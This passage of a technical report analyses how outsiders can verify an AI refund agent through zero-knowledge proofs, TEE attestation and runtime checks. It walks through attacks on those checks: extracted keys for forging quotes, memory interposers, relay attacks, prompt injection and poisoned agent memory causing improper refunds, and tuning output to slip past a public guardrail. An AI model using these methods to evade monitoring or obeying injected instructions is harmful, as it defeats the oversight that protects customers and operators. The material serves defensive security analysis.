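1. The retailer publishes a commitment *C* to the approved program. Like a digest, it identifies one program and no other.
2. The program runs inside the zkVM, which records every step.
3. The zkVM turns the record into equations that hold only if each step followed the program's instructions, and computes a proof that they hold.
4. The payment processor checks the proof against *C*, the public inputs and the output.

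The proof establishes that there is a program *P* and a private input *w* such that

*P*(*x*, *w*) = *y* and Commit(*P*) = *C*

where *x* is the public input and *y* is the output. For the $640 claim, the approved program outputs a request for a person's approval. The operator can run any other code on the same machine, but has no practical way to make a valid proof that the approved program ordered an immediate payment. This assumes that the proof also covers the policy file, and that the program demands a signed record of any approval. The payment processor must also insist on a proof with each order. If it accepts orders without one, the operator can simply leave the proof out.

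*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype of such a system, called BAID. Each agent's blockchain identifier includes a commitment to its program, a hash of its configuration and its user's identity. The agent first proves that its operator's face matches a stored template, then that its configuration matches the published hash. It then produces a proof for each turn, which consists of receiving a message, calling a remote model and running a tool. Each proof includes a check of the previous one, so omitting or reordering a turn breaks the chain.

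The prototype used a zkVM called RISC Zero on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 gigabytes of memory. Lin and colleagues measured these costs:

| Step | Run the program | Create the proof | Verify the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face check | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration check | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
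| Second turn | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Third turn | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

Creating a proof took roughly 1,700 to 2,600 times as long as running the program. The whole sequence took about 2 minutes and 43 seconds, which a customer can wait for a refund. But a retailer with 1,000 three-turn refund conversations a day would need about 32 hours of proving time each day on this computer for the turns alone, so it would need at least two such machines or a faster one.

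Proof size is a less obvious problem. In Lin and colleagues' measurements, each step added about 250 kilobytes, which contradicts the claim in their technical appendix that the final proof stays at 150 to 250 kilobytes however many turns there are. If growth continued at the measured rate, the proof for a 100-turn conversation would be about 25 megabytes and take over two seconds to verify.

The proofs also leave out the language model, which runs on the provider's servers. BAID tries to prove only where the model's reply came from, by using the zkVM to check the record of the encrypted connection. Proving the model's calculation would take far more computation. If the proof took 2,000 times as long as the calculation, a two-second reply would need more than an hour. The real time would probably be longer, because a large model does much more arithmetic per second than the small program in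 BAID's test.

BAID may not prove even the origin of the reply. The connection uses TLS, the standard protocol for secure web traffic, in which both ends share the keys that authenticate the messages. Anyone who holds the client's keys could therefore have written the server's half of the record too. The host operator can read those keys on the retailer's machine, so premise 2 applies again. Some other designs avoid this by including an independent party in the connection, but the protocol Lin and colleagues describe has none. Their claim that an attacker cannot substitute a false reply therefore seems too strong against a hostile host operator, one of the adversaries they list.

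The face check has a similar gap, because the proof shows that two sets of facial measurements match but not that a camera has just taken one of them. A zkVM guarantees only the calculation, so somebody else has to guarantee the inputs. BAID is good evidence that a small agent program can produce proofs on an ordinary computer, but much weaker evidence that an outsider can trust all of the program's inputs.

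Zero-knowledge proofs also hide private inputs only from the verifier. The machine that creates the proof has to read them, so the host operator can too. A customer who wants to hide an order history from the retailer's administrator would still need a TEE, which Allen and colleagues describe as able to hide any part of a computation.

### Running the work again

An auditor can also check the agent's work by repeating it. For a refund, the auditor runs the approved program with the policy file and recorded inputs, then compares the output with what the agent did. If the agent paid $640 immediately but the approved program requests approval, the auditor has found a discrepancy, regardless of what the agent's machine reported about its own code. In BAID's test, running the program took less than 20 milliseconds per turn, compared with about 40 seconds for a proof.

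The comparison works only if the same inputs always give the same output, which is true of the 100-dollar rule but often not of a language model. Models commonly pick words partly at random, and even without that randomness, small differences in rounding between processors can change a reply. The auditor can treat the recorded reply as an input and check only what the program did with it, but neither this check nor a zkVM would detect a false reply in the record.

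The auditor can repeat a random sample of the work instead of all of it. If each refund has a 5% chance of being picked, the auditor has a 90% chance of finding at least one improper refund when there are 45 of them. Sampling can therefore expose a raised limit that affects many customers, but it will probably miss a single improper refund given to a friend. The retailer must also hand over a fixed record of all refunds before it learns which ones the auditor will pick.

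Blockchains routinely check a program's result by repeating the work. As Allen and colleagues explain, a group of computers runs the same program and agrees on the result, so no single operator can change it. Optimistic execution requires less computing because it accepts one computer's result and repeats the work only if somebody challenges it within a set period. For refunds, the payment processor would have to hold the money until that period ended, or risk finding an error after the money had gone. Repeating the work also requires somebody else to see the customer's order, which a zero-knowledge proof would avoid.

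### A checker that somebody else controls

Defenders of software checks can accept this argument but note that it applies only to an adversary who controls the machine that produces the evidence. A support employee or a misled agent usually does not. If the checker runs on another machine or under another administrator, such an adversary cannot supply answers from an approved copy.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for agents on supercomputers. Its system, AEGIS, has a collector on each computer that records what the agents ask the operating system to do. A central verifier compares these records with rules about which files, network addresses and tools each task may use, and can suspend or end a job that breaks them. Because AEGIS checks behaviour rather than digests, it can catch a hijacked agent whose code is unchanged.

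AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that its developers had implemented, with a median delay of less than a second. In a separate test, the rules alone detected 75% of attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised detection to 100% for attacks that produce recognisable patterns. The developers wrote the attacks themselves, so these figures may overstate the system's performance. The developers also assume that the adversary does not start with root access (full administrator rights) and that the defender controls the verifier and the collectors. Someone with root access to one of the computers could falsify what its collector sends, so the earlier argument about an approved copy applies here too.

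A separate machine is useful only if a separate person controls it. Wurster and colleagues point out that Tripwire, a program that detects changed files, depends on a trusted operator to read the results and act on them. They also note that monitoring an operating system from a separate processor does not protect against a hostile user who owns the computer. The retailer could put its security team in charge of the checker and let another team run the agent. A dishonest administrator would then need a colleague's help or would have to attack the checker's evidence at its source. This separation is useful within the company but is not enough for a customer who distrusts the company.

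For the refund limit, it is simpler to have the payment processor refuse any refund above $100 that lacks an authorised person's signature than to prove which policy file the agent uses. Even if the host operator raised the agent's own limit, the $640 would not be paid, as long as the signing key is kept off the agent's machine. The processor can only enforce rules about information it receives, such as an amount or a signature. The filter on outgoing messages and the instruction to check the order record before asking for a refund govern what happens inside the agent, so the processor cannot enforce them.

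## How far the hardware's signature can be trusted

An outsider who distrusts the host operator needs evidence the operator cannot forge. In a confidential virtual machine, that evidence depends on the hardware's signature. The verifier relies on the chip to keep its signing key secret, the firmware to switch on the protections it reports, the start-up software to measure the right files, and the connection to end at the machine that produced the quote. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found failures at all four points.

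### What server processors gave up

A server's memory modules are separate from its processor, so anyone who opens the case can reach the wiring between them. The processor therefore encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to memory. Write *k* for the encryption key, *a* for the address and *v* for the value to be stored there. Current server processors from Intel and AMD compute the ciphertext *c* roughly as

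*c* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *v*)

This is deterministic encryption. As long as the key stays the same, the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. The earlier version of SGX, for consumer computers, added a number *n* that changed with every write:

*c* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *n*, *v*)

Suppose the refund agent keeps its limit at one address and an observer records the encrypted traffic. Every write looks new with the second formula, but with the first, the observer can tell when the limit goes from 100 to 1,000 and back, because the ciphertext for 100 reappears. The observer can't read the limit directly, but if there are only a few possible values, they may be able to work out which ciphertext stands for which value. Intel describes the result of one such attack as a dictionary for translating ciphertext into plain text.

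Server processors also dropped protection against replay, in which the processor reads an old value as if it were current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing property freshness and compares the memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. Suppose the retailer once approved a limit of $1,000 and now lowers it to $100 in the running agent. If the new value never reaches memory, the agent keeps reading 1,000, which still decrypts correctly, and the customer with the $640 claim gets paid at once.

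The change was needed to protect more memory. *Obelix* (2025) explains that early SGX protected so little memory that the processor could keep a fresh number for each piece of it, but that method does not scale to virtual machines with many gigabytes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the limit on protected memory rose from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

A rough calculation shows how much storage and checking freshness requires at that scale. If each 64-byte block needs an 8-byte counter, 512 megabytes of memory need 64 megabytes of counters, and 1 terabyte needs 128 gigabytes. Somebody could replay the counters too, so the processor has to check them against further counters, in a tree whose top stays inside the chip. If every block of counters covers eight blocks below it, the tree has about 8 levels for the smaller memory and 12 for the larger one. In the worst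 case, the processor has to check every level each time it reads a value. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel discontinued the consumer version partly because of performance.

AMD's design also let the hypervisor read a protected virtual machine's ciphertext, so a host operator could look for repeated values without touching the hardware. Intel's SGX stopped other software from reading an enclave's ciphertext. AMD has since added ciphertext hiding, which blocks such reads on newer processors. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a customer can require the feature when the virtual machine starts, and the attestation report shows whether it is on. A verifier of AMD reports should therefore check it along with the debug setting.

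### Devices between the processor and its memory

Four recent attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board installed between a memory module and the rest of the server. Researchers disclosed WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail in autumn 2025, and DDRop in September 2026.

| Attack | Hardware | Property that failed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4; Intel SGX | Secrecy of repeated values | SGX attestation keys |
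| Battering RAM | DDR4; Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Separation of memory addresses | Read and write access to SGX memory, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Secrecy of repeated values | The key that certifies SGX and TDX quotes; a signing key from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Freshness | Control of a TDX virtual machine and forged TDX attestation; less on AMD |

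WireTap only observes memory traffic, while Battering RAM makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory, which exposes data that should be out of reach. Intel and AMD had already released fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, but KU Leuven, the university where part of the team works, says Battering RAM shows that the underlying hardware remains exposed. SecurityWeek reports that, according to the researchers, software or firmware updates cannot fix the problem.

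Both of those attacks concerned third-generation Xeon processors, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). A few weeks later, the TEE.fail attack extended WireTap's method to DDR5 memory, which newer servers use. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding switched on, a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from a device on the memory bus. They extracted a signing key from a standard encryption library running inside a confidential virtual machine.

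These attacks are cheap. Earlier work had put the cost of an interposer setup at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. KU Leuven puts the cost of Battering RAM's device at less than 50 euros. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, DDRop's device costs under $200, and the attack requires both brief physical access and control of the server's software. The retailer's administrator has both if the server stands in the back office, while a thief who gets into a data centre for five minutes has only physical access.

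### A forged quote that passes every check

TEE.fail reports the most serious result for attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the key that signs quotes, from a machine that Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", so the machine appeared to be maintained and correctly configured. With the extracted key, they could certify their own signing keys and sign any SGX or TDX quote they liked.

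Suppose someone uses such a key to sign a quote for the refund agent while running the $1,000 version on an unprotected computer. Every signature in the chain is valid up to Intel's root. The forger enters the latest firmware version, turns the debug flag off, copies the approved measurements, and computes the data field from the payment processor's nonce and the connection's public key. All five checks (*S*, *F*, *B*, *R* and *D*) pass, so the verifier accepts the quote.

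An ordinary simulator cannot produce a validly signed quote because it lacks a genuine hardware key. If it has an extracted key, a verifier cannot distinguish its quotes from a real enclave's by inspecting them, and needs information from outside the quote to tell the two apart.

Chuang and colleagues broke the guarantees of real applications that rely on dstack, Phala's software for running containers in TDX. Two of the applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for language models, passed NVIDIA's attestation with evidence from a GPU in a different computer, while the work ran without any TEE protection. A design such as Omega, which ties the GPU's report to the main processor's signature, can prevent that substitution only if the main processor's signature is genuine.

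A key service would be deceived in the same way and would give the forged refund agent its payment credential. The damage can spread further in Secret, a blockchain network that runs private programs in SGX, because all the computers that validate its transactions share one master key. Without needing to forge a quote, Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the private data of the whole network. dstack's key service has the same weakness if each server stores the whole root key rather than a share of it.

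### Software attacks on the key and firmware

An attacker can sometimes get the chip's key without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attack gains control of the chip's security processor, then extracts the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

AMD derives a different attestation key for each firmware version, so that a machine with old firmware cannot sign as if it had the new one. Anyone who has a chip's seed can derive its key for any version. Requiring the latest firmware normally protects a verifier against known flaws, but if a Milan chip's seed has leaked, the verifier could still receive a forged report signed with the matching key.

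Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, works without extracting the signing key. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the start-up firmware that a cloud provider controls could prevent AMD's security processor from setting up a table that governs access to protected memory, yet the processor still reported a successful start. The researchers could then forge attestation reports, or switch a virtual machine into debug mode after its owner had verified it. The attack worked every time and required neither physical access nor any program inside the virtual machine.

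AMD's threat model treats the start-up firmware as untrusted, so the design was supposed to stop this kind of attacker. The researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5 processors and reported it to AMD in August 2025. AMD also lists firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4. Until AMD released its updates, a verifier that required the newest firmware would still have accepted a vulnerable machine.

StackWarp lets a hostile host operator redirect a program inside a running confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany used it to recover a private key from one faulty signature and to run their own code with the highest privileges in the virtual machine. If a host operator did this to the refund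 agent after start-up, the launch digest would still be correct. AMD rated the flaw medium in severity and released processor updates in July and October 2025, before the public disclosure in January 2026. For virtual machines that most need protection, the researchers also advised turning off hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two tasks at once.

Software attacks like these last two are in some ways less worrying than the interposers, because the manufacturer can release an update and the verifier can refuse machines without it. But a leaked seed or certification key remains useful to whoever copied it, even if the manufacturer later fixes the flaw.

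### The measured software

Even if the key is intact and the firmware is sound, the quote is only as useful as the software it describes. zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack is the best evidence of this because it traced a real system from the TDX registers to the application's containers. It found weaknesses in the production image and its firmware that a host operator could have exploited without stealing a key or altering a digest.

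Phala's later release addressed the findings, but it protects customers only if verifiers stop accepting the older image. A host operator could start the old image, obtain a valid quote for it and exploit its weakness unless the payment processor has removed that image's digests from its reference values.

An audit like this examines only one system and gives no guarantee about the next release. But these problems are ordinary software errors that developers know how to find and fix, and they do not suggest that measurement itself is unworkable.

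### A genuine quote at the wrong end of the connection

An operator who can answer a software check from an approved copy can sometimes do the same with hardware attestation, using a relay attack. Suppose the payment processor connects to a machine that runs the $1,000 version. That machine forwards the nonce to a genuine enclave running the approved agent and returns the enclave's genuine quote. If the quote covers only the nonce, the payment processor accepts it and takes refund orders from the wrong agent.

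Including the connection's public key in the quote is supposed to prevent this, since the private key should exist only in the approved agent's enclave. Sardar (2026), a researcher at TU Dresden, shows that this protection fails if somebody supplies the private key from outside when the agent starts, or if a flaw leaks it. A machine that has the key can then present the enclave's genuine quote and complete the connection itself. The data-field check confirms that the enclave included the public key in its quote, but not that the enclave has the only copy of the private key.

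Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko of IBM and Jean-Marie Jacquet of the University of Namur presented this result to an IETF working group in January 2026. They studied attested TLS, which adds attestation to an ordinary secure web connection. Some designs exchange the attestation evidence during the handshake, while the two sides are still setting up the connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that all the current implementations of this type were vulnerable to relay attacks.

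Abstract Machines' *TLS and TEEs* lists the affected systems:

- Cocos AI, the company's own system for running AI work in confidential virtual machines
- Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp
- Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems
- a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group

NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the vulnerability's entry in the US government's database, lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel hardware. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the severity 7.5 out of 10 and describes the attack as complex and requiring local access, which fits the need to obtain a private key first. Sardar points out that an extensive security audit by the firm Trail of Bits missed the flaw, so a clean audit of a product's code is weak evidence that its protocol is sound.

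The researchers tested seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection, and none prevented relays, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, accepts the finding but argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke a particular way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna has a commercial interest in this view, but the attack supports it, because the quote in a relay is genuine and the verifier is wrong about who is using it.

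A repair therefore has to tie the evidence to one completed connection. Every completed TLS connection has a secret shared by its two ends. Let *s*₁ be the secret between the payment processor and the relaying machine, and *s*₂ the secret between the relaying machine and the genuine agent. The agent could compute a value *f*(*s*₂) from its own connection and include it in the quote. The payment processor would check for *f*(*s*₁), so it would reject a relayed quote. The agent must compute the value itself inside the enclave, because if it accepted values from outside, the relaying machine could have it put *f*(*s*₁) in the quote. It must also wait until the handshake is over, because the final secret doesn't exist before then.

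Products and standards will take time to change. In July, Sardar listed three draft IETF specifications with the same vulnerability and announced that five more vulnerabilities were being disclosed, three of them with a severity of 9.1. SC Media reports that the working group is adding formal verification to its standards, which is sensible after an audit missed this flaw. For a product already in use, a customer should ask when in the connection the agent produces its evidence and what that evidence covers, since neither can be determined from a newer version number alone.

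### Who is supposed to guard the server

Intel and AMD do not dispute the interposer attacks. Intel says TEE.fail does not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation because it also considers such attacks out of scope. Both companies place DDRop outside their threat models too. Their server products are meant for data centres whose operator keeps strangers away from the machines.

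This is a reasonable division of work for a retailer that rents a virtual machine from a large cloud provider. The retailer may worry about intruders or careless administrators who reach the server over the network, while the provider's guards and locked rooms protect against physical attacks using circuit boards. Wombatech (2025) describes the physical protections at Amazon, Microsoft and Google as extremely robust, but adds that governments might be able to compel these companies to attack their own enclaves.

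Many other users choose an enclave because they don't trust the operator. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEEs as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data. That separation fails if the company that runs the chip can extract its key for less than $1,000. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that let anyone join from anywhere with a valid attestation. One of their tests was on BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars in value each month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and profit by trading ahead of other people's transactions without being noticed.

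Users also can't check whether the vendors' condition holds, because a standard attestation quote identifies the chip and the code but not where the chip is. "We don't know where the hardware is," Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind WireTap and TEE.fail, said in an interview that Wombatech reproduces.

A certification key stolen from one machine can be used anywhere, so guarding one data centre does not solve this problem. The retailer's administrator could buy a second-hand server, extract its key at home, and sign a quote for an agent that supposedly runs in a well-guarded cloud. If the payment processor accepts every genuine Intel processor, it depends on the physical security of all of them. The vendors' position is adequate only if the verifier also knows which machines to accept.

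### Restricting which machines count

The simplest way to apply that knowledge is a list of approved processors. Chuang and colleagues recommend that users accept only individual chips that they know to be in secure places. A key from the administrator's second-hand server would then be useless. Suppose each accepted chip independently has a probability *p* of having lost its key. For *N* accepted chips, the chance that at least one stolen key would work is

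P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If the chance *p* that any one chip's key has been extracted is 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one key has been extracted is about 63% for 100,000 accepted chips and 0.02% for 20. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a short list of accepted chips reduces the risk even if the chips themselves are no safer. The list does not help if the operator of a listed machine extracts its key, and somebody has to update the list whenever the refund agent moves to another server.

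Evidence of location avoids some of that work. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) concerns evidence that a confidential virtual machine runs in a known data centre, and Chuang and colleagues report that users have been moving towards such methods since TEE.fail. On Google's cloud, for example, a verifier that requires both Intel's and Google's signatures for the same machine would reject a quote from the administrator's home. But the verifier would have to trust Google to be honest about its own machines. A retailer with a server in its back office could not use this method.

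*TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse machines, regardless of who manufactured the TEE. Intel similarly points to platform certificates as evidence of who controls a machine. For the refund agent, the auditing firm could inspect a hosting company and vouch for its servers, and the payment processor would require the firm's endorsement as well as a valid quote. This evidence is stronger if the firm visits once a year and seals the server cases than if it accepts a signed promise, but even then an employee could open a case the day after the visit.

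Intel can revoke a machine's certificate only after it learns that someone has extracted the machine's certification key. Verifiers with a current revocation list will then refuse that machine's quotes. Researchers report the keys they extract, but a thief has every reason to keep quiet. A forged quote looks valid, so the first sign of a theft may be a series of unexplained refunds. Revoking every affected processor model would also stop undetected thieves, but it would shut out all the honest operators who use those models.

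Better memory protection would address the cause. Intel offers an optional memory mode with cryptographic integrity, which lets the processor detect altered data. This mode does not guarantee that data is fresh, because an old value can still pass the check if it comes with its old integrity code. Chuang and colleagues say Intel has indicated that no processor update can change the encryption engine in current chips. They call for more research into non-deterministic encryption that covers large memories. *TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

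Until such processors exist, the payment processor can limit the damage a forged quote can do. Besides requiring a person's signature for large refunds, it can issue payment credentials that expire within an hour and have a total spending limit. Someone with an extracted key could still run an altered agent and read customers' orders, but could not use one accepted quote to make unlimited payments.

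## Does unchanged code mean unchanged behaviour?

Suppose the hardware works as designed, nobody has stolen a signing key, and the payment processor has received a genuine quote in which every measurement matches. It still has to decide how far to trust the next refund order. That depends on three separate claims:

1. The machine loaded the approved code.
2. The machine is still running that code, and nobody has altered it in memory.
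3. The agent acts as the retailer intended.

A quote is direct evidence only that the machine loaded the code. The code stays unaltered if the enclave keeps outsiders out and the program has no flaw that lets them in. Even then, the agent may not act as intended. According to Otsuka and colleagues, a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave, partly because the same weights can give different outputs for the same input.

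### How an approved agent can make a bad refund

The agent's next action *a* depends on more than its code:

*a* = *f*(*C*, *W*, *S*, *X*, *ρ*)

Here *C* is the governing code, *W* the model weights, *S* the agent's stored memory, *X* the current input and *ρ* the random choices the model makes as it picks words. A measurement can fix *C*, and also *W* if the model runs on the measured machine. The other three change from one conversation to the next. The refund agent can therefore go wrong in at least four ways while its policy file still has the digest h1:

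- Untrusted input. A customer's message contains a sentence that the model takes for an instruction from the retailer. The model requests a $90 refund for an order that arrived in good condition, and the program pays because $90 is below the limit.
- Changed memory. During an earlier conversation, the agent saved a note that this customer's claims need no checking. The model reads the note and doesn't look up the order.
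- A replaced model. The model's provider puts a new version behind the same name. The retailer's configuration file still contains that name, so its digest is the same, but the new model may grant claims that the old one refused.
- A flaw in the approved code. The rule compares each refund with $100 but ignores earlier refunds for the same order, and the reviewer didn't notice. The customer who claims $640 gets six payments of $100 and one of $40, and no person approves any of them.

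In all four cases, the machine loaded the approved code and nobody altered it.

In Nguyen and Husain's tests of Agent Trust Infrastructure, adding attestation did not change the share of prompt injections stopped, which stayed at 52%. The agent's safety against this attack depended on the model. The 52% is an average across five models, two of which never resisted the injected instructions, while another resisted them 93% of the time.

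But unchanged code guarantees some kinds of behaviour. If the program that enforces the limit is correct, and the agent has no other way to reach the payment tool, then no message, note or replacement model can get a single $640 payment through without a person's approval. This holds for every value of *W*, *S*, *X* and *ρ*, so a verifier only needs to check *C*. The rule "Refund only customers whose orders went wrong" is different because the model has to judge each customer's story. Reading the code can't show that the model will judge correctly, so the retailer has to test it.

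A retailer can therefore make its measurements more useful by moving rules out of the prompt and into the program. A limit on total refunds per order would stop the seven payments, whichever model requested them.

### After the machine has loaded the code

MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review from a US non-profit research organisation, divides the evidence about a machine into three layers. The platform layer covers the TEE and its firmware, the image layer covers the application as stored, and the runtime layer covers the operating system's kernel and the programs while they run. Most of the systems described so far provide evidence for the platform and image layers. Attestation at launch is well established, but attestation during operation "remains largely undefined", according to the draft.

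An enclave doesn't protect the agent from memory errors in its own software. A measured program can also load something that nobody measured. For example, if the refund agent downloads its system prompt after start-up, the quote is the same whatever the prompt contains.

Control-flow attestation is one way to examine a program after it has loaded. *TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works on embedded devices. Whenever the program reaches a branch, a point where it could continue in more than one place, the device logs where it goes next. A remote verifier then checks whether the approved program could have followed the logged path.

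For the refund agent, this would detect an attacker who made the program jump past the approval step, because the approved program contains no such jump. It might not detect an attacker who changed the limit in memory from 100 to 1,000. The $640 claim would then take the ordinary path for small refunds, and every destination in the log would be legitimate. The verifier would need to know the claim amount to see that the path was wrong.

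The log also grows quickly. A processor that executes a billion instructions per second and branches at every fifth one would produce 200 million entries per second. At 8 bytes each, that is 1.6 gigabytes per second, which is one reason the method suits small devices better than servers. The log would reveal little about a language model's judgement anyway, because the model performs much the same operations whether it recommends a refund or refuses one.

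### A public guardrail around a private agent

Some developers leave part of the agent out of the measurement on purpose. A developer may want to keep the system prompt secret, but customers then have only the developer's word that the agent has a guardrail. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, provide evidence that the guardrail ran, without revealing the rest of the agent. The procedure has five steps:

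1. The developer puts a public guardrail and its settings into an open-source wrapper program. All the agent's inputs and outputs, and any tool calls, pass through this wrapper.
2. The TEE loads the wrapper and records its measurement, *m*.
3. The wrapper loads the private agent. Nothing in *m* depends on this agent.
4. The user sends a message *x*, and the agent produces a response *r* under the guardrail's supervision. The wrapper computes *d* = *H*(*x*, *r*).
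5. The TEE signs a document that contains *m* and *d*. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with a measurement computed from the public source, and recomputes *d* from the conversation.

If everything matches, the user has evidence that this guardrail was in force when the agent wrote this response. The retailer could do the same for its refund limit by putting the $100 rule in a public wrapper and keeping its prompt private. A customer could then confirm that the rule applied to their claim.

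Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon signs the document, and used GPT-5.1 as the agent's model. The two guardrails they tried were Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a program that looks up factual claims on the web.

They then changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. This is good evidence that they implemented the hashing and signatures correctly, but none of these trials tested whether a harmful response could get past an unaltered guardrail.

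The enclave made every step slower:

| Step | With the enclave | Without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Agent's response in the Llama Guard test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Agent's response in the Loki test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

Creating a signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. Jin and colleagues report an average slowdown of 34%, which matches the two rows of the Llama Guard test, but the average across all four rows is 30%. These percentages are rough because the times varied widely (the 2,828-millisecond figure had a spread of 1,663 milliseconds).

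The enclave needed a machine that costs $0.192 per hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw. For a month of continuous use, that is roughly $138 instead of $7.50. The enclave needs the more expensive machine mainly because it has to hold a complete small operating system in memory along with the guardrail. The ratio would be smaller for an agent that already needs a larger machine.

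### Why a working guardrail is not proof of safety

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise their system as proof of safety, and their own measurements support the warning. On unsafe content, Llama Guard had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that it flagged, and precision is the share of flagged texts that really were unsafe. The F1 score combines the two:

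F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

Out of 100 unsafe texts, this guardrail would flag 54 and miss 46. It would also wrongly flag about 38 safe texts. The 46 misses would also come with a valid document, because the guardrail did run.

Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can practise on a copy until harmful responses get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof and still misleads its users. The private agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to bypass the guardrail, for instance by running commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to text that the machine can't execute, such as prompts. They also advise users to accept only guardrails that the research community considers best practice.

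In Jin and colleagues' prototype, Llama Guard did not run in the enclave, because the wrapper called it through an outside service. The measurement *m* therefore covers the instruction to call Llama Guard but not the model that answered, so the service could replace that model without changing *m*. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

The version that lets the agent offer proofs in a chat also leaves the user's message out of *d*. A signed "your refund is approved" would then be valid evidence that the agent produced those words, but not of which claim it was answering.

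Their sample conversation shows why a user should run the check. The agent says the signed document contains its exact reply about an investment. The reply on screen begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000", but the signed text begins "No. Do not put the whole". The mismatch may be a mistake in the example, but the two texts would have different digests.

Many of these problems come from using a model as the guardrail. The refund limit is a fixed comparison between two numbers, so recall and precision don't apply, and a developer can't use clever wording to get a refund of 640 past a limit of 100. For such a rule, proof that the guardrail ran is much closer to proof that the agent obeyed the rule, provided the wrapper has no flaws.

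### Private code and audits tied to a digest

The retailer may not want to publish the rest of its agent, because customers who could read the system prompt would learn what to say to get a refund. The payment processor can still compare digests, but it can't tell from a match what the code does, only that the code hasn't changed since yesterday.

Such a digest can still be useful in a dispute. If the retailer gave the digest to an auditing firm in June and showed its source code to a court in October, the court could use the digest to confirm that the code was the June version.

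A plain digest can also reveal a secret. Someone who knows everything in the policy file except the limit can hash the file with each whole-dollar amount from $1 to $10,000 and see which digest matches, which takes a computer well under a second. The retailer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the file before hashing it, and showing that value only to the auditor.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a similar conflict at a public funding agency. Applicants could tailor their proposals to the scoring rules if they knew them, but they also want evidence that the agency applied the rules it declared. In the proposed design, a TEE signs a record for each application. The record contains digests of the original document and a cleaned-up version, measurements of the model and scoring rules, the time, and the resulting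 evaluation. An independent auditor can check this record without the agency publishing the rules.

Bicakci claims only that attestation certifies that the right model and rules processed the unmodified document and that nobody changed the result afterwards, not that the decision was good. The software that cleans up each document, partly to remove hidden instructions to the model, runs outside the TEE, so an auditor has to repeat the cleaning and compare digests to make sure that nobody dropped a paragraph.

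The same idea works for a whole agent if an auditor ties a report to its digest. The auditor reads the private source code, builds it, computes the measurement *m* and signs a statement:

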